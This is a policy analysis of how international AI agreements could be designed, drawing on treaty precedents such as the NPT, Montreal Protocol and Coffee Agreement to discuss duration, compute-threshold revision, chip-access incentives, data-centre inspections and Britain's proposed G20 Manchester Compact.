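Most international agreements have an end date. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) reports that just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80% of economic ones have a fixed term. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) finds that governments are more likely to set an end date when they are uncertain about the future and reluctant to take risks.

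The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, for example, gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. The quotas would have been almost impossible to settle in a permanent agreement, so governments agreed to renegotiate after a few years. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, counts this as durable cooperation, even though each agreement was temporary.

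The NPT's initial 25-year term fits the same logic. Onderco points out that governments don't yet know who will benefit when they start an agreement, so they hesitate to bind themselves forever. Uncertainty is probably only part of the explanation, since *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the existing legal and institutional setting also shapes how long governments make their agreements.

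A five-year AI agreement might attract governments that would refuse a permanent one, but it could also expire with nothing to replace it, as the fixed-term New START treaty did. An agreement that renews automatically unless a majority of members votes to end it would be much safer than one that needs a new treaty at the end of each term.

### What a drafter cannot choose

Drafters can choose a treaty's duration, voting rules, inspectors and payments, but they have to work with the existing number of producers, the available substitutes and the attitude of the great powers.

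A ready substitute may be the hardest of these features to do without. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology without one. The INF Treaty fits this pattern, because both sides could still launch missiles from ships, submarines and aircraft. The NPT did not test it, because the five nuclear powers kept their weapons. An AI agreement might avoid this problem by limiting only the most dangerous abilities and leaving companies free to sell everything else, but those abilities are not always easy to separate from the rest.

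Great-power backing also affects which designs are possible. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state which expects to become more powerful gives up a chance at better terms later when it agrees to make a treaty hard to leave. If the United States and China each expect to win the competition in AI, neither has much reason to agree to this. Being hard to leave was the one feature that set both lasting treaties apart from the three failures.

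### Easy to revise and easy to drop

The four AI measures look quite different from the treaties. In this table, "costly exit" refers to what a government or company would lose by ending its own measure.

| Feature | Compute thresholds in law | Chip export controls | Company safety frameworks | Safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision without new legislation | EU yes, California no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
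| Long or indefinite term | Yes | Yes | Until the company changes it | Until the government changes it |
| Costly exit | Some, since repeal takes a new law | Little | Little | Little |
| Benefits reserved for participants | Access to the market | Easier purchases for some allies | None | Expert testing |
| Payments to the reluctant | No | No | No | No |
| Verification | Mostly developers' own reports | Mostly sellers' checks on buyers | Occasional outside reviews | Tests by agreement |
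| Permanent expert body | The EU's AI Office | BIS | None | Yes, but without a statute |
| Few producers | At the frontier | Yes | At the frontier | At the frontier |
| Cheap substitutes | No | Some Chinese chips | No | No |
| Great-power backing | EU and some US states | United States, against China | Mixed | Strong in Britain, weaker in the United States |

Most of the AI measures are more flexible than the NPT ever was, but nothing about them would make their owners regret giving them up. Making AI rules more adaptable is sensible for compute thresholds, but it would do little to help company frameworks or the institutes last, because their owners can already change them at will.

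### Should experts revise the trigger?

The Montreal Protocol's panels advise governments at least every four years, which would be far too slow for a compute threshold. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 1,300 in four years (6⁴ = 1,296). To keep a threshold within a factor of two of its intended level, regulators would have to lower it about every five months (ln 2 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 0.39 years).

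An expert panel could do this if its recommendations took effect automatically unless a majority of governments objected within, say, 60 days. Governments could still block a change but wouldn't have to negotiate each one. A panel would also be less likely than a legislature to neglect the number for several years.

The panel would have two serious difficulties. First, the people who know most about new training methods work for a few companies that the threshold would affect, and they may not be allowed to share what they know. Second, the panel would need the power to raise or replace the threshold, since one that keeps falling would cover more and more small developers. Giving experts that much discretion is easier to defend if crossing the threshold leads only to a test than if it leads to a ban.

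### Trade restrictions and shared benefits

The closest AI equivalent of the ozone trade bans would be an agreement to sell advanced chips, or rent time on them, only to members. Because so few suppliers provide these chips, this could work for some years. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on AI that could match people at most tasks, proposes an "AI cartel" as an alternative to traditional arms control.

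But the incentives are worse than they were for CFCs. A member that refused to sell chips to outsiders would lose revenue and might speed up the growth of a foreign rival, whereas the ozone bans protected members' companies. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it could no longer threaten China with exclusion and would have to offer to lift some restrictions in return for China joining. That could be a powerful inducement, but Congress seems unlikely to support it at the moment.

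Governments could also bar companies from non-member countries from selling AI services in their markets. Sánchez García and colleagues warn that companies, unlike armies, can move to places with looser rules, and mention that Meta withheld a model from the EU. A company could not avoid a rule that covers every seller in a market by moving its head office, but it could choose not to sell there. A large bloc could bear that loss more easily than a single country. Such a rule would not stop people from downloading a model whose weights are public.

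Rewards may be easier to agree on than penalties. Guaranteed access to advanced AI would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join an agreement and stay in it. Without a guarantee, access can be insecure. Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, which offers a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, to Europe on 2 June 2026, but Europe then lost access. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) describe this loss in *Access is Not Safety* and argue for a multinational partnership.

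Civilian nuclear help under the NPT also brought some members closer to a bomb. Members of an AI agreement could avoid this problem by sharing a service instead of the model itself. For example, a joint centre could use the model to search for software flaws in members' hospitals and power grids without giving anyone the weights. The centre could stop helping any country that left, which would discourage members from leaving.

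### Inspecting large computing sites

Most proposals for an AI treaty include some way to check what happens in data centres. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, looked for lessons in five security arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties, the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive goods. They concluded that strong verification is essential, and that an AI agreement should also:

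- give leading AI countries extra influence while representing every region
- balance openness against commercial and military secrets
- employ technical experts who can keep up with the field
- offer benefits to countries that join

The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has been proposed as a model for sharing influence. It has 35 member countries, 13 chosen for their advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected.

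The five cases support the lesson on verification less than they first seem to. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, although Iran was subject to inspections. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was not inspected. Inspectors then confirmed a good deal in Iran, so inspections are valuable, but an AI agreement would also need to protect whistleblowers. Discovering a violation did not guarantee a response either. The chemical weapons body suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria at the UN Security Council. The cases also all come from security, so they leave out the Montreal Protocol, which relied much less on inspectors.

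For AI, inspections would most naturally start with large sites because they are hard to hide. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so about 8,000 of them running at 40% of full speed could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a year. Inspectors could find a site of that size from its power supply and cooling. But if efficiency rose sixfold each year, after two years about 220 chips could produce the same capability, using roughly as much electricity as a large office building. Inspections would still cover the newest and most capable models as long as those needed the largest sites, but they would gradually stop covering older models.

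Access is another obstacle. Miars and colleagues think reporting duties could transfer to AI fairly easily, but deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to get. Governments have also become less willing to accept inspections. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, count 17 new arms agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

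The trigger for an inspection also matters. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection at 12 hours' notice, and the accused country cannot refuse. But a member has to make the accusation, and none did in the convention's first 25 years. Annual inspections of every site above a certain size would not require one government to confront another.

Josephine Schwab studied such triggers to find out whether nuclear agreements share a distinctive design that could transfer to AI. She compared nuclear, chemical and biological agreements since 1963 that the United States, Russia or China signed. Schwab chose these because the same powers would have to negotiate over AI, and because AI could contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear disasters. This makes the cases more relevant but excludes agreements that all three powers refused to sign. The comparison therefore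 cannot show drafters of an AI treaty which triggers led those powers to refuse.

Another idea from the nuclear field is to set up the inspectorate and the limits under separate treaties. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which supports shutting down advanced AI research now, notes that separate treaties created the International Atomic Energy Agency, the NPT and the START limits. The agency has outlived several arms treaties. An AI inspectorate with its own founding treaty might likewise survive the failure of a particular limit.

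### Britain's Manchester Compact

The most prominent current proposal is much less detailed. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
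2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails on incidents and independent checks would be useful even in a modest agreement. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, and most outside testing still needs companies' consent. The plan also has the beginnings of an expert body, since the UK AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 next meets, in Miami.

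As announced, however, the compact has no penalty for leaving, no benefit reserved for members and no procedure for updating its standards. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Britain could reserve some of that help, such as early warnings from model tests, for members, but withholding urgent warnings from anyone would make everyone less safe.

Support is uncertain too. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the plan needs both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles. The G20's existing statement, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026),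 is mainly about productivity and industrial growth. India may be more receptive, because Narendra Modi has already used a G20 session to call for a global AI compact that includes human oversight (Outlook India, *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*).

If the great powers refuse, Britain could start with a smaller group. Tefera and colleagues recommend the approach that produced the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Governments committed to a goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes so that no country had a veto, and included campaign groups. 111 states signed, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and Russia and Ukraine have since used the weapons.

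A small AI agreement could influence outsiders more than the cluster munitions treaty did, because American developers want to sell in Europe, Britain and India. Members could require any company that sells in their markets to report incidents and accept independent tests. That would take national laws, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own. This order is risky because a failed negotiation would leave Britain with neither an agreement nor a law. Parliament could establish the AI Security Institute in law and give it the power to demand tests without waiting for the United States or China.
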